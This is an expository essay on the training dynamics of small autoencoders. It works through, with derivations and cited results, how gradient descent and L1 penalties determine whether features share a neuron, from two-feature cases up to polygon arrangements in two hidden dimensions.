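# How gradient descent in small networks decides which features share a neuron

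## Features, neurons and training as a dynamical system

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through several layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every input. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the network makes few errors on a set of examples.

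To understand how a trained network works, people often start by collecting the inputs that activate one neuron most strongly. If these inputs have a single thing in common, the neuron is monosemantic. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles, so its activity alone doesn't show that an image contains a dog. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired".

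Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, but the loss does not always determine which kind of neuron results. Two sets of weights can have exactly the same loss even though one gives every property of the input its own neuron and the other puts two properties on one neuron. Which set a training run reaches then depends on the starting weights and the path training takes from there. Explaining the outcome therefore means studying training as a dynamical system, a system whose state changes over time by a fixed rule. For very small networks, much of this can be worked out by hand.

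### Features and the toy autoencoder

"Feature" usually means a property of the input that a network can represent, but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the last one and admit that it is slightly circular. This problem doesn't arise in their small models, because they generate the data themselves and can define each input coordinate as one feature.

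Their basic model is an autoencoder, a network with the task of reproducing its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input x has n coordinates, one per feature. Each coordinate is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has m coordinates and computes

h = Wx = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n.

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Column i is the encoding vector W_i, the direction along which the network writes feature i into the hidden layer, and the k-th entry of W_i is the weight of feature i on neuron k. The output uses the same matrix a second time, turned on its side:

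x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The vector b holds one adjustable offset, or bias, per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error (x_i − x'_i)², summed over all features and averaged over the data. Elhage and colleagues also weight each feature's error by its importance, but this factor can be omitted when all features are equally important.

Multiplying out WᵀW shows that, before the ReLU, output i equals |W_i|² x_i, plus (W_i·W_j) x_j for every other feature j, plus the bias. If two encoding vectors are at right angles, W_i·W_j is zero and neither feature affects the other's output. If they overlap, feature j produces a false output for feature i, called interference. When feature i is absent, the ReLU cuts off negative interference, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too. With 20 features of unequal importance and 5 hidden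 dimensions, the model without a ReLU always learned the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with a ReLU did the same on dense data, but on sparse data the cut-off let it represent more than five features along overlapping directions.

Most of the mathematics concerns a simplified loss. When S is close to 1, nearly every input that contains anything at all contains a single active feature. If that feature always has the value 1 and the biases are zero, the loss summed over the n possible inputs is

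L = Σ_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i·W_j)².

Elhage and colleagues call the first part feature benefit and the second interference. The loss is zero exactly when every encoding vector has length 1 and every pair of them is at least 90 degrees apart. Under the simplification, two features are never active together, so two encoding vectors that point in opposite directions add nothing to the interference term. This limitation matters later on.

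### When it makes sense to speak of a neuron

So far nothing in the model gives the individual hidden coordinates any meaning. Take an orthogonal matrix O, which rotates or reflects the hidden layer without stretching it, and replace W by OW. Then

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW,

and every output stays the same. One can start from a network in which each hidden coordinate carries one feature, rotate it, and obtain a network in which every coordinate carries a mixture, with identical behaviour and identical loss. To ask whether features "share a neuron" here is to ask about the observer's choice of axes. The question needs a privileged basis, a set of axes that something in the network or the loss singles out. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of that kind.

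Two small changes to the autoencoder supply one. The first puts a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, h = ReLU(Wx). Cutting off negative coordinates and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first, so the symmetry is gone. The second adds an L1 penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. In the simplified setting, where the input is a single feature with value 1, the hidden activations are just the entries of W_i, and the loss becomes

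L = Σ_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² + λ Σ_i |W_i|₁,

where |W_i|₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. An encoding vector of length 1 along an axis, such as (1, 0), pays λ. The same vector turned by 45 degrees has entries of about 0.71 and pays about 1.41 λ. The penalty therefore makes it cheaper to keep a feature on one neuron, though it leaves open whether another feature sits there too.

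If the hidden layer in the ReLU variant has its own biases, training makes them all positive. This shifts the neurons into the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so the model becomes linear again. Elhage and colleagues consider this a significant drawback of the variant.

The choice of optimizer can make training depend on the coordinate axes. Under plain gradient descent, if the loss depends on W only through WᵀW, rotating the weights rotates the gradient by the same amount, so two runs that start as rotated copies remain rotated copies. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that, for models built from a product of two matrices, Adam does not preserve this match between runs, because squaring gradients coordinate by coordinate does not commute with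 rotation. In one experiment, Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrix products that determine their attention differed by 56%. These results concern matrix products and attention rather than the toy autoencoder, and dependence on the axes is a weaker property than a tendency to line features up with them. They are still a reason to check which optimizer was used before assuming that a linear layer has no preferred axes.

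### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using overlapping directions. It is different from polysemanticity, though the two words are often used as synonyms. Two small matrices show the difference. In both, rows are neurons, columns are features, and a semicolon separates the rows.

The matrix W = (1/√2) [1 −1; 1 1] encodes two features in two neurons, with the feature directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the columns of W are orthogonal unit vectors, so WᵀW is the identity matrix and the network reproduces every input perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for defining superposition by the angles between encoding vectors rather than by neuron responses. *Polysemanticity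 and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) likewise lists rotation and non-orthogonal vectors as separate causes of polysemantic neurons.

The second matrix, W = [1 −1], puts two features on one neuron. Feature 1 raises the neuron's value and feature 2 lowers it. For the input (1, 0), the hidden value is 1, the decoder computes (1, −1), and the ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which is correct. For the input (1, 1), the hidden value is 0, and both features are lost from the output. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error when each feature is independently present, with value 1, with probability p. The error is 2p² if the features share the neuron, and p if one feature gets the neuron and the output for the other is always zero. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best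 linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Scherlis and colleagues measure the difference between such cases by the capacity of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

C_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)².

The sum includes j = i. Each feature has capacity 1 in the rotated matrix and 1/2 in [1 −1]. Because rotation doesn't change capacity, capacity can be used to detect superposition but not polysemantic neurons. If a layer with a privileged basis is in superposition, representing more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must carry two of them. But neurons can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough dimensions for every feature.

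### Training as motion on a surface

Collect all the weights into one long vector θ and think of the loss L(θ) as the height of a landscape above the point θ. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step downhill,

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest ascent and η is the learning rate. A ball rolling on the surface is a fair picture, provided that it rolls through thick syrup: it has no momentum and moves only because the ground slopes where it is. If the steps become very small, the jumps merge into a continuous path, the gradient flow,

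dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Along this path the loss can only fall or stay level, because dL/dt = −|∇L|². For the simplified autoencoder with an L1 penalty, gradient flow moves each encoding vector according to

dW_i/dt = 4(1 − |W_i|²) W_i − 4 Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j) W_j − λ sign(W_i).

The first term stretches W_i towards length 1, the second pushes it away from every other encoding vector that is at less than a right angle to it, and the third shrinks all its nonzero entries at the same speed. Dropping the two factors of 4, as some treatments do, is equivalent to rescaling time and λ.

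A simple example for the remaining definitions has two features, two neurons and no penalty, with each feature confined to its own neuron. Let u be the weight of feature 1 on neuron 1 and v the weight of feature 2 on neuron 2. If the two cross weights start at zero, they stay there. The loss is L = (1 − u²)² + (1 − v²)², and the flow is du/dt = 4u(1 − u²), with the same equation for v.

A fixed point, or critical point, is a place where the ground is level and the ball stops: ∇L(θ) = 0. Here that requires u and v each to be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine fixed points. To find out what happens to a ball nudged away from one of them, one needs the curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and a small displacement δ from a fixed point changes as

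dδ/dt = −Hδ.

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ, the displacement therefore scales as e^(−μt), so it decays if μ is positive and grows if μ is negative. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits how big a step gradient descent can safely take. In the example, H is diagonal with entries 12u² − 4 and 12v² − 4, so a weight at 1 or −1 contributes an eigenvalue of 8 and a weight at 0 contributes −4.

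At (1, 1) both eigenvalues are 8, so the point is stable, and a run nudged slightly away returns to it. At (1, 0) they are 8 and −4, so the point is a saddle, where the loss rises along u and falls along v. Here the network has learned feature 1 but not yet feature 2. If v starts at exactly zero, the run stays at the saddle, but any nonzero v, however small, grows like e^(4t) and moves the run away. At (0, 0) both eigenvalues are −4, so the point is a local maximum of the loss.

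The basin of attraction of a fixed point θ* is the set of starting points from which the flow converges to θ*, {θ(0) : θ(t) → θ* as t → ∞}. Starting points with u and v both positive lead to (1, 1), and each of the other three sign combinations leads to its own corner. The basins meet along the lines u = 0 and v = 0, so two runs that start very close together but on opposite sides of one of these lines end at different corners.

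The full models add two complications. First, once the cross weights can change, (1, 1) is no longer an isolated minimum, because the loss stays at zero when both encoding vectors rotate together or when the angle between them opens beyond 90 degrees. The Hessian has eigenvalue zero along these directions, so a ball displaced along them neither returns nor rolls away. For the original autoencoder with two hidden dimensions, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, point out that rotation puts every critical point in a continuous family of equivalent ones, and they judge a point's curvature only after setting that freedom aside. Second, the L1 penalty puts a V-shaped crease in the landscape wherever a weight is zero. The gradient does not exist at the crease, but a weight can stay there as long as the gradient of the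 rest of the loss with respect to that weight is smaller than λ in magnitude, so such points also count as fixed points.

### Two explanations of shared neurons

Neurons may become polysemantic because a network has more useful features than dimensions. When the features are sparse, packing them together gives a lower loss than leaving some out. Elhage and colleagues support this explanation with the ReLU variant, trained on ten features and five neurons. Every neuron was monosemantic when features were active in about half of the inputs or more, and every neuron was polysemantic when they were active in 8% or fewer. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that it can also arise by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature, because random starting weights can favour the same neuron for two unrelated features and training then strengthens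 the overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to regularization, such as an L1 penalty, and to noise in the neurons. They also state that the two explanations are compatible. A layer too narrow for its features can contain accidental sharing in addition to the sharing it cannot avoid.

The evidence that features share neurons because there are too few neurons mainly shows which solutions have low loss. For each sparsity level in the ten-feature experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 models and displayed the one with the lowest loss. They report that typical runs often looked similar, but displaying only the best model leaves out the runs in which an unlucky starting point led to a worse solution.

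Two features can come to share a neuron by chance, even when sharing does not lower the loss. With two features, two neurons and the L1 penalty, W = [1 0; 0 1] gives each feature its own neuron, while W = [1 −1; 0 0] puts both features on the first neuron and leaves the second idle. In both cases the encoding vectors have length 1, the angle between them is at least 90 degrees, and the penalty is 2λ, so the losses are equal. The losses would differ if the two features were sometimes active together, because their opposite weights would cancel on the shared neuron and both features would be lost.

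The vocabulary is less settled than the two explanations. The shared pair in this last example counts as superposition under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, because its encoding vectors overlap and a decoder can still recover both features. It does not count under the definition that compares the number of features with the number of dimensions, because the layer has a dimension to spare. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use "incidental interference" for features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together. This is a form of efficient packing, so it is closer to the first explanation than to the second.

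The difference matters in practice when someone widens the layer. Once there are as many neurons as features, a shortage of neurons no longer forces features to share. But two features that share a neuron by accident can keep sharing it. Near W = [1 −1; 0 0], the penalty pushes any small weight on the idle neuron back to zero, so gradient descent has no downhill path to the arrangement where each feature has its own neuron.

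## A worked case: two features and one or two neurons

The smallest network in which features can share a neuron has two features and one neuron. Each encoding vector is then a single number, W_1 = a and W_2 = b. If the two features never occur together, the simplified loss becomes

L = (1 − a²)² + (1 − b²)² + 2 ReLU(ab)² + λ(|a| + |b|).

The interference term has a factor of 2 because each feature disturbs the other's output. The calculation below starts from this loss and comes from no published source, but it needs nothing beyond differentiation. The gradient flow for a is

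da/dt = 4a(1 − a²) − 4b ReLU(ab) − λ sign(a),

and swapping a and b gives the equation for b. The state of the network is a point in a plane, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. In the upper right and lower left quadrants the two weights have equal signs. In the other two they have opposite signs, so ab is negative and the interference term vanishes.

### Without a penalty, the signs decide

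When λ = 0 and the two weights start with opposite signs, the equations separate into da/dt = 4a(1 − a²) and db/dt = 4b(1 − b²), so each weight grows to magnitude 1 independently of the other. The flow ends at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), where the loss is zero and one neuron represents both features.

With equal signs, both equations contain the same factor:

da/dt = 4a(1 − a² − b²),  db/dt = 4b(1 − a² − b²).

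The ratio a/b therefore never changes. The point moves along a straight line through the origin and stops where a² + b² = 1. In these quadrants the loss simplifies to

L = 1 + (1 − a² − b²)²,

so it equals 1 everywhere on that arc. At (1, 0) the network reproduces feature 1 and always outputs zero for feature 2. At the midpoint, where both weights are 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, either feature alone produces the output (½, ½). That gives a squared error of ½ for each of the two inputs, again a total of 1.

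The larger weight gains no advantage. Take a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. Feature benefit makes a grow at a relative rate of 4(1 − a²) = 1.44 and b at 3.36, because b is further from 1. Interference subtracts 4b² = 0.64 from the first rate and 4a² = 2.56 from the second, so both weights grow at a relative rate of 0.80. The rates match because, with equal signs, the output ReLU never cuts anything off, and the network behaves like a linear autoencoder with one hidden dimension. Such a network can keep only one direction of the input, and when two features are equally frequent and equally important, no direction in their plane is better than another.

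*Incidental polysemanticity*, an early write-up of the work by Lecomte and colleagues, calls it a benign collision when two large weights on one neuron have opposite signs, and a malign one when they have equal signs. It describes interference driving one or both weights to zero in a malign collision. In this smallest case, however, interference and feature benefit together drive neither weight to zero. If the starting signs are random, half of all runs reach the shared solution with zero loss, and the other half stop at a point on the arc that depends only on the starting ratio of the weights.

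The end of the arc at (1, 0) is stable on one side only. A small positive b stays where it is, but a small negative b grows in magnitude like e^(4t), and the network moves to (1, −1).

Unequal importance removes the tie. If the errors on the two features are weighted by I_1 and I_2, the loss along the arc is I_1 b² + I_2 a², and the flow drifts towards the more important feature whichever of a and b was larger at the start. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size, with an output bias, while varying sparsity and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They compared the results with the calculated losses of the arrangements [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. Both the trained networks and the calculation showed sharp boundaries between regions where the second feature is ignored, has the neuron to itself or shares it. They averaged over ten runs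 at each setting after discarding the run with the highest loss, so their diagram mostly describes the results of good runs, while the flow above describes what an individual run can reach from its starting point.

### The penalty turns a tie into a contest

Now let λ be positive. For two positive weights, the flow is

da/dt = 4a(1 − a² − b²) − λ,  db/dt = 4b(1 − a² − b²) − λ.

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the penalty:

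d(a − b)/dt = 4(1 − a² − b²)(a − b).

Inside the unit circle, the gap between the weights grows at the relative rate 4(1 − a² − b²). Without the penalty, the weights would come to rest on the circle and the gap would stop growing. The penalty reduces both weights by the same absolute amount, which is a larger fraction of the smaller one. This keeps them slightly inside the circle, so the gap continues to widen until the smaller weight reaches zero and stays there. This is a two-weight case of a more general winner-take-all law.

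The surviving weight stops changing where 4a(1 − a²) = λ. For λ = 0.1, this equation has two positive solutions, about 0.987 and 0.025. The larger is the weight's final value. The smaller is a threshold, close to λ/4, below which the penalty outweighs the feature benefit and the weight shrinks to zero. If λ exceeds about 1.54, the equation has no positive solution, and every weight shrinks to zero regardless of its initial size.

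Two equal weights can also balance when 4a(1 − 2a²) = λ. For λ = 0.1, the larger solution is a = b ≈ 0.694. Along the diagonal, where both weights change together, the Hessian at this point has eigenvalue 12(a² + b²) − 4 ≈ 7.57, so the flow quickly corrects errors in the length of the weight vector. Across the diagonal, where one weight grows and the other shrinks, the eigenvalue is −4(1 − a² − b²) = −λ/a ≈ −0.144. The symmetric point is therefore a saddle, and the flow leaves it about fifty times more slowly than it approaches.

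When the weights have opposite signs, the two equations again separate. The size of b follows d|b|/dt = 4|b|(1 − b²) − λ, which does not depend on a. b therefore survives if its size starts above about λ/4, regardless of how strongly the other feature already uses the neuron.

The main fixed points for λ = 0.1 are as follows. Swapping the features or reversing both signs gives the others of each kind.

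| Weights (a, b) | Loss | Stability | What the neuron carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.987, −0.987) | 0.199 | stable | both features |
| (0.987, 0) | 1.099 | stable | feature 1 only |
| (0, 0) | 2 | stable | nothing |
| (0.694, 0.694) | 1.140 | saddle | an equal mixture |
| (0.987, −0.025) | 1.101 | saddle | feature 1, with feature 2 at the threshold |

The phase portrait shows where the flow goes from each point in the plane. Points in a small square around the origin, reaching about 0.025 in each direction, flow to zero. In the upper right quadrant, points outside the square first move outward until they are just inside the unit circle. Then they turn and move slowly along it, away from the diagonal and towards the nearer axis. The neuron ends up representing feature 1 if the point starts below the diagonal and feature 2 if it starts above. In the lower right quadrant, nearly all points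 flow to the shared state (0.987, −0.987). The exceptions are in two strips 0.025 wide along the axes, where the weaker weight shrinks to zero. The remaining two quadrants are copies of these, turned by 180 degrees.

The creeping stage takes time proportional to 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, if the smaller weight is half the larger when the flow gets near the circle, it takes about 6.5 units of time to disappear. If it is nine tenths of the larger, it takes about 19. A weight that starts at 0.1 with no competing weight gets close to its final value in about one unit of time. So if a run is stopped early, a neuron can appear shared even though more training would have removed one of its features.

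How often each outcome occurs depends on the size of the starting weights relative to the threshold. Suppose both weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. At λ = 0.1, about 32% of starts lead to the shared state, 64% to a single feature and 4% to a dead neuron. Doubling λ cuts the shared outcomes to about 19% but raises the dead ones to about 15%. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a similar trade-off in trained toy networks, where too weak a penalty left more polysemantic solutions and too strong a penalty hurt task performance. Those networks can store a feature in more ways than this one can, so the results agree only in direction.

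### When both features can be present

So far the two features have never appeared in the same input. Suppose instead that each is present independently with probability p, always with the value 1. For the case without a penalty, Shi and colleagues calculated an expected squared error of p for a neuron given to one feature and 2p² for the opposite-sign arrangement [1, −1]. The equal mixture [1, 1]/√2 reproduces the input (1, 1) perfectly but has a squared error of ½ when exactly one feature is present, so its expected squared error is p(1 − p).

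The mixture therefore has a lower loss than a dedicated neuron at every p, and a lower loss than the opposite-sign arrangement once p exceeds 1/3. This explains a result that Tom McGrath reported in a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He calculated the exact expected loss for two features and one neuron without biases, with feature values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. When sparsity was low and both features were important, he found a minimum with both weights near 1/√2. He called this the "confused feature" regime, and it was not among the three arrangements in the original comparison. His feature values differ from the ones used here, so the boundary at 1/3 does not apply exactly to his case.

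A training run can get stuck at the mixture even when it is not the best arrangement. For every input with feature 1 alone, there are p/(1 − p) inputs with both features. This ratio is close to p when p is small, so inputs with both features add about p(a − b)² to the loss along the arc. That term pulls the weights towards the midpoint, while the penalty pushes them towards the ends. The midpoint changes from a saddle to a stable state when p exceeds about 0.35λ, and the ends are no longer stable above λ/2. At λ = 0.1, these limits are only 0.035 and 0.05. McGrath also found loss surfaces with two separate minima and noted that the better one can have a much smaller basin of attraction.

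### A second neuron rescues equal signs

With only one neuron, some error is unavoidable if both features can be present at the same time. A second neuron makes a perfect solution possible. The question is whether gradient flow can reach that solution starting with both features represented by the first neuron.

For equal signs it can. Return to features that never occur together, with no penalty, and take any point on the arc. Add small weights u and v on the second neuron, so that W_1 = (a, u) and W_2 = (b, v). To second order, the loss changes by

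−2(bu − av)².

The arc has become a set of saddles with an escape rate of 4, the same rate at which a small weight grows from the origin. Unless the two encoding vectors are exactly parallel, the angle between them grows to 90 degrees and the loss falls to zero. With a penalty, the losing feature can still grow on the second neuron if its weight there is above about λ/4 once the first neuron is dedicated to the other feature.

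For opposite signs the second neuron changes nothing as long as the features never meet. The shared state W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = (−1, 0) keeps its zero reconstruction error when either vector tilts slightly. Inputs that contain both features break this flatness. Let such inputs again have relative weight p, leave the penalty out for the moment, and write

W_1 = (a, u),  W_2 = (−b, v),

where a and b are near 1 and u and v are small. When both features are present, the hidden layer holds (a − b, u + v). Before the ReLU, the two outputs are

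a(a − b) + u(u + v) and −b(a − b) + v(u + v).

At the original shared state both are zero, where the ReLU has its corner, so the state shifts before any tilting begins. If a rises slightly above b, the first output becomes positive and the error on the joint input falls by about 2(a − b), while the error on the single-feature inputs rises by about 4(a − 1)² + 4(b − 1)². Minimizing the total, with the joint-input term multiplied by p, gives a = 1 + p/4 and b = 1 − p/4. When both features are present, the output for feature 1 is now slightly positive and the output for feature 2 is zero. A mirror-image solution has b larger than a.

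From this shifted state, tilting the vectors changes two parts of the loss. The single-feature inputs contribute

−2(1 − a²)u² − 2(1 − b²)v² ≈ pu² − pv²,

because W_1 is now slightly too long and W_2 slightly too short. On the joint input, the first output grows by u² + uv, which contributes −2p(u² + uv). The second output stays below zero and contributes nothing. The total, to leading order in p, is

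−p(u + v)².

If u = −v, the loss does not change, because that tilt only rotates both vectors together. But if both vectors tilt towards the same side of the first axis, the loss falls, and the flow gives d(u + v)/dt = 4p(u + v). So the shared state is a saddle with an escape rate of about 4p. For p = 0.01, the tilt takes 25 units of time to grow by a factor of e, while an error in the length of a vector shrinks by the same factor in about an eighth of a unit.

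The loss keeps falling after the first small tilt. If both vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is ψ, the joint input contributes 2p cos²ψ to the loss, which falls to zero as ψ decreases from 180 to 90 degrees. Without a penalty, features that sometimes occur together should therefore end up at right angles whenever there are enough neurons. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found this in ReLU autoencoders trained on 12 correlated features. At intermediate widths the features formed opposite-sign pairs, and as the hidden layer approached the width of the input, each feature got its own orthogonal direction.

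### Why the penalty keeps them together

The L1 penalty reverses the result for small tilts. It adds λ(|u| + |v|), and it also shortens a and b slightly, which adds a small quadratic term. The total change is

λ(|u| + |v|) − (λ/2)(u² + v²) − p(u + v)².

The first term is linear in the tilt and the other two are quadratic, so for small enough tilts the first outweighs them. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, a tilt of u = v = 0.1 removes about 0.0014 from the loss and adds 0.02. The shared state is again a local minimum, even though giving each feature its own neuron would now have a lower loss. If the penalty also applies to the hidden activations of the joint input, tilting raises the loss slightly more.

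The size of the obstacle is easiest to see along one particular route. Hold W_1 at (1, 0) and turn W_2, at constant length 1, from (−1, 0) through an angle θ to (0, 1). The loss along the way is

2p cos²θ + λ(1 + cos θ + sin θ).

With the same values, the loss starts at 0.22, rises to a peak of about 0.25 at roughly 37 degrees, and ends at 0.20. Raising p to 0.1 moves the peak to about 11.5 degrees and reduces the rise from 0.03 to 0.01. When the features occur together more often, the barrier is smaller and comes earlier, but for any positive λ the loss still increases along the first part of this route.

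This bears on a disagreement in the comments under *Incidental polysemanticity*, whose experiments used only inputs with a single feature. One reader predicted that if features could occur together, polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero if the probability of this was high enough and training ran long enough. The reply was that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, so the winner-take-all dynamic should usually dominate. Without a penalty, the calculation supports the reader's prediction. When there is a penalty and the features rarely occur together, longer training under gradient flow does not separate a pair that has already settled on one neuron. The calculation does not show whether joint inputs would have kept the pair apart earlier, while each feature still had sizeable weights on both neurons. Noise or finite steps could also carry the weights over a barrier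 that gradient flow cannot cross.

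## Which arrangements of features training can settle in

Gradient flow has few stopping points with two features and one neuron. Larger autoencoders have many more, which can be pictured as ways of packing vectors. A loss of zero requires every pair of encoding vectors to be at least 90 degrees apart. In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can meet this condition, and reaching 2m requires m pairs of opposite vectors, with each pair perpendicular to the others. Two hidden dimensions can therefore hold four features without error if the features never occur together, but a fifth would have to overlap with another feature.

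### Regular polygons

Chen and colleagues worked out the consequences for two hidden dimensions. In their high-sparsity limit, every input contains exactly one active feature. Its value varies evenly between 0 and 1, and each output has a trainable bias. When feature i has the value x, its own output is ReLU(|W_i|²x + b_i) and should be x. Every other output j is ReLU((W_i·W_j)x + b_j) and should be zero. These errors have exact integrals. For instance, if the overlap a = W_i·W_j is positive and b_j lies between −a and 0, the false output contributes

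∫₀¹ ReLU(ax + b_j)² dx = (a + b_j)³ / (3a).

With all biases at zero, the full loss is the simplified loss from the earlier sections divided by 3n. If we multiply the full loss by 3n, a feature whose output is always zero adds 1 to it.

The central result is that regular polygons are critical points of this loss. In a k-gon, k encoding vectors of equal length point to the corners of a regular polygon and share the same bias. The other n − k features have zero vectors and negative biases, so the network does not represent them. The table below gives the lengths and biases for six features. The fourth and fifth columns, and the loss of the 4-gon, are calculated from these values.

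| Arrangement | Length | Bias | Smallest value that registers | Largest false output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon, two features ignored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1111 |
| 5-gon, one feature ignored | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.06874 |
| 6-gon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.04819 |

The 4-gon, which consists of two opposite pairs, reproduces four features perfectly and loses the other two. In the 5-gon, neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, so each feature produces a false output for its two neighbours. The negative bias removes most of this false output, and the vectors' extra length makes up for what the bias takes from the feature's own output. However, the bias also makes the network miss any feature whose value is below 0.21. The 6-gon represents one more feature than the 5-gon, but it misses features at somewhat higher values too.

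Which polygon is best depends on the biases. Without them, the best regular pentagon has vectors of length 0.92 and a loss of 0.80, and the best hexagon has a loss of 2. With six features, the pentagon ignores one, which brings its total loss to 1.80, compared with 2 for either the square or the hexagon. Trainable biases reduce the pentagon's loss, excluding the ignored feature, to 0.24 and the hexagon's to 0.87, which makes the hexagon better.

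Adding a corner to the polygon can raise the loss. Chen and colleagues find that a heptagon contributes 1.75 to the loss and an octagon 2.77. Going from seven corners to eight adds 1.02, slightly more than the reduction of 1 from representing another feature. A network with eight features therefore has a lower loss if it arranges seven in a heptagon and ignores the last, although both arrangements are critical points. For nine or more features, a computer search up to 203 found no polygon containing all of them unless their number was a multiple of four. The equations had solutions at every multiple of four checked, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that these are critical points too.

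### Stable without being best

Whether these points are minima or saddles matters for training. Chen and colleagues show that a polygon with five to eight corners is a local minimum when it leaves some features out. The loss near it is a sum of squares with positive coefficients in some directions and flat in the rest, so the minimum is not isolated. With six features, gradient flow can come to rest at the pentagon even though the hexagon has a lower loss. The ignored feature's negative bias keeps its output at zero for every input, so small changes to its vector or bias don't affect the loss, and the gradient for both is zero.

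Training can also get stuck when the sixth output is active. Suppose the sixth feature has a zero vector but a bias of 1/12, its average value in this data. This is the best constant guess for the feature, and the loss is 0.06180. The output is active for every input, so gradient descent can adjust the sixth vector. In units where an ignored feature contributes a loss of 1, giving that vector a small length ε lowers the loss by 2ε² because the sixth feature is represented slightly better. But the positive bias stops the ReLU from removing interference, so the five other features together add 3.42ε², and the bias itself adds another 0.25ε². Terms proportional to ε cancel because the vectors of a regular pentagon sum to zero. The total change is +1.67ε², so gradient flow shrinks the sixth vector back to zero. Chen and colleagues computed the Hessian for all weights and biases at this point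 and found that every eigenvalue was positive except the single zero that comes from rotation.

This may explain a discrepancy between two papers. Elhage and colleagues remark in a caption that models will not embed six independent features as a hexagon. Chen and colleagues calculate that the hexagon has the lowest loss of any known arrangement, yet they never saw stochastic gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon. The hexagon may be the best arrangement but hard to reach. However, the two papers used data of different sparsity, so the best arrangement may have differed between them.

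Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points for six features, though they do not claim the list is complete. Fifteen of the families are variants of the 4-gon. In some variants, a feature sits at a corner of the square, but its bias is so negative that its output is always zero. Training can stall near several of these before reaching a lower loss. The Hessian test used for the pentagon fails at the 4-gon because the right angles and zero biases put the outputs exactly at the corner of the ReLU, as in the opposite-sign pair of the previous section, so the curvature depends on the direction of the nudge.

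Polygons also survive some difference in how often features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features and two hidden dimensions, where each feature was active in 5% of inputs, and then varied the frequency of one feature. As it became rarer, the other vectors moved into its space and the pentagon deformed smoothly. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the loss curves of two arrangements crossed, and the lowest-loss solution jumped from the deformed pentagon to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature ignored. Gradient descent had trouble moving between the two arrangements and many runs ended in the worse one, so the researchers trained each model several times and kept the best result.

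When features are independent and equally frequent, the loss is the same whichever features end up next to or opposite each other, so the starting weights determine the arrangement. Correlations remove much of this freedom. With four features in two dimensions, pairs that always occurred together ended up at right angles, while pairs that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. With three co-occurring pairs, there was no room for right angles, and the features in each pair ended up side by side in a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues conclude that comparing separately trained models is not a reliable way to reveal polysemantic neurons, because features may not regroup at random.

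### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Feature arrangements in a layer with thirty dimensions are harder to draw than polygons in two, so they need a numerical description. One such measure is the capacity from the first section, |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)², which Elhage and colleagues call the dimensionality D_i of a feature. For each member of an opposite pair of unit vectors, it is 1/(1² + (−1)²) = 1/2. In a regular k-gon with at least three corners, each represented feature has dimensionality 2/k, whatever the length of the vectors, which gives 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 1/3 for a hexagon.

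Because the formula squares the overlaps, it ignores their signs. It gives each feature in a pair half a dimension whether their vectors are identical or opposite. The network confuses two features with identical vectors, but it reproduces an opposite pair perfectly as long as the two are never active at the same time. Dimensionality therefore measures how crowded a direction is, but not how well the network reproduces the features.

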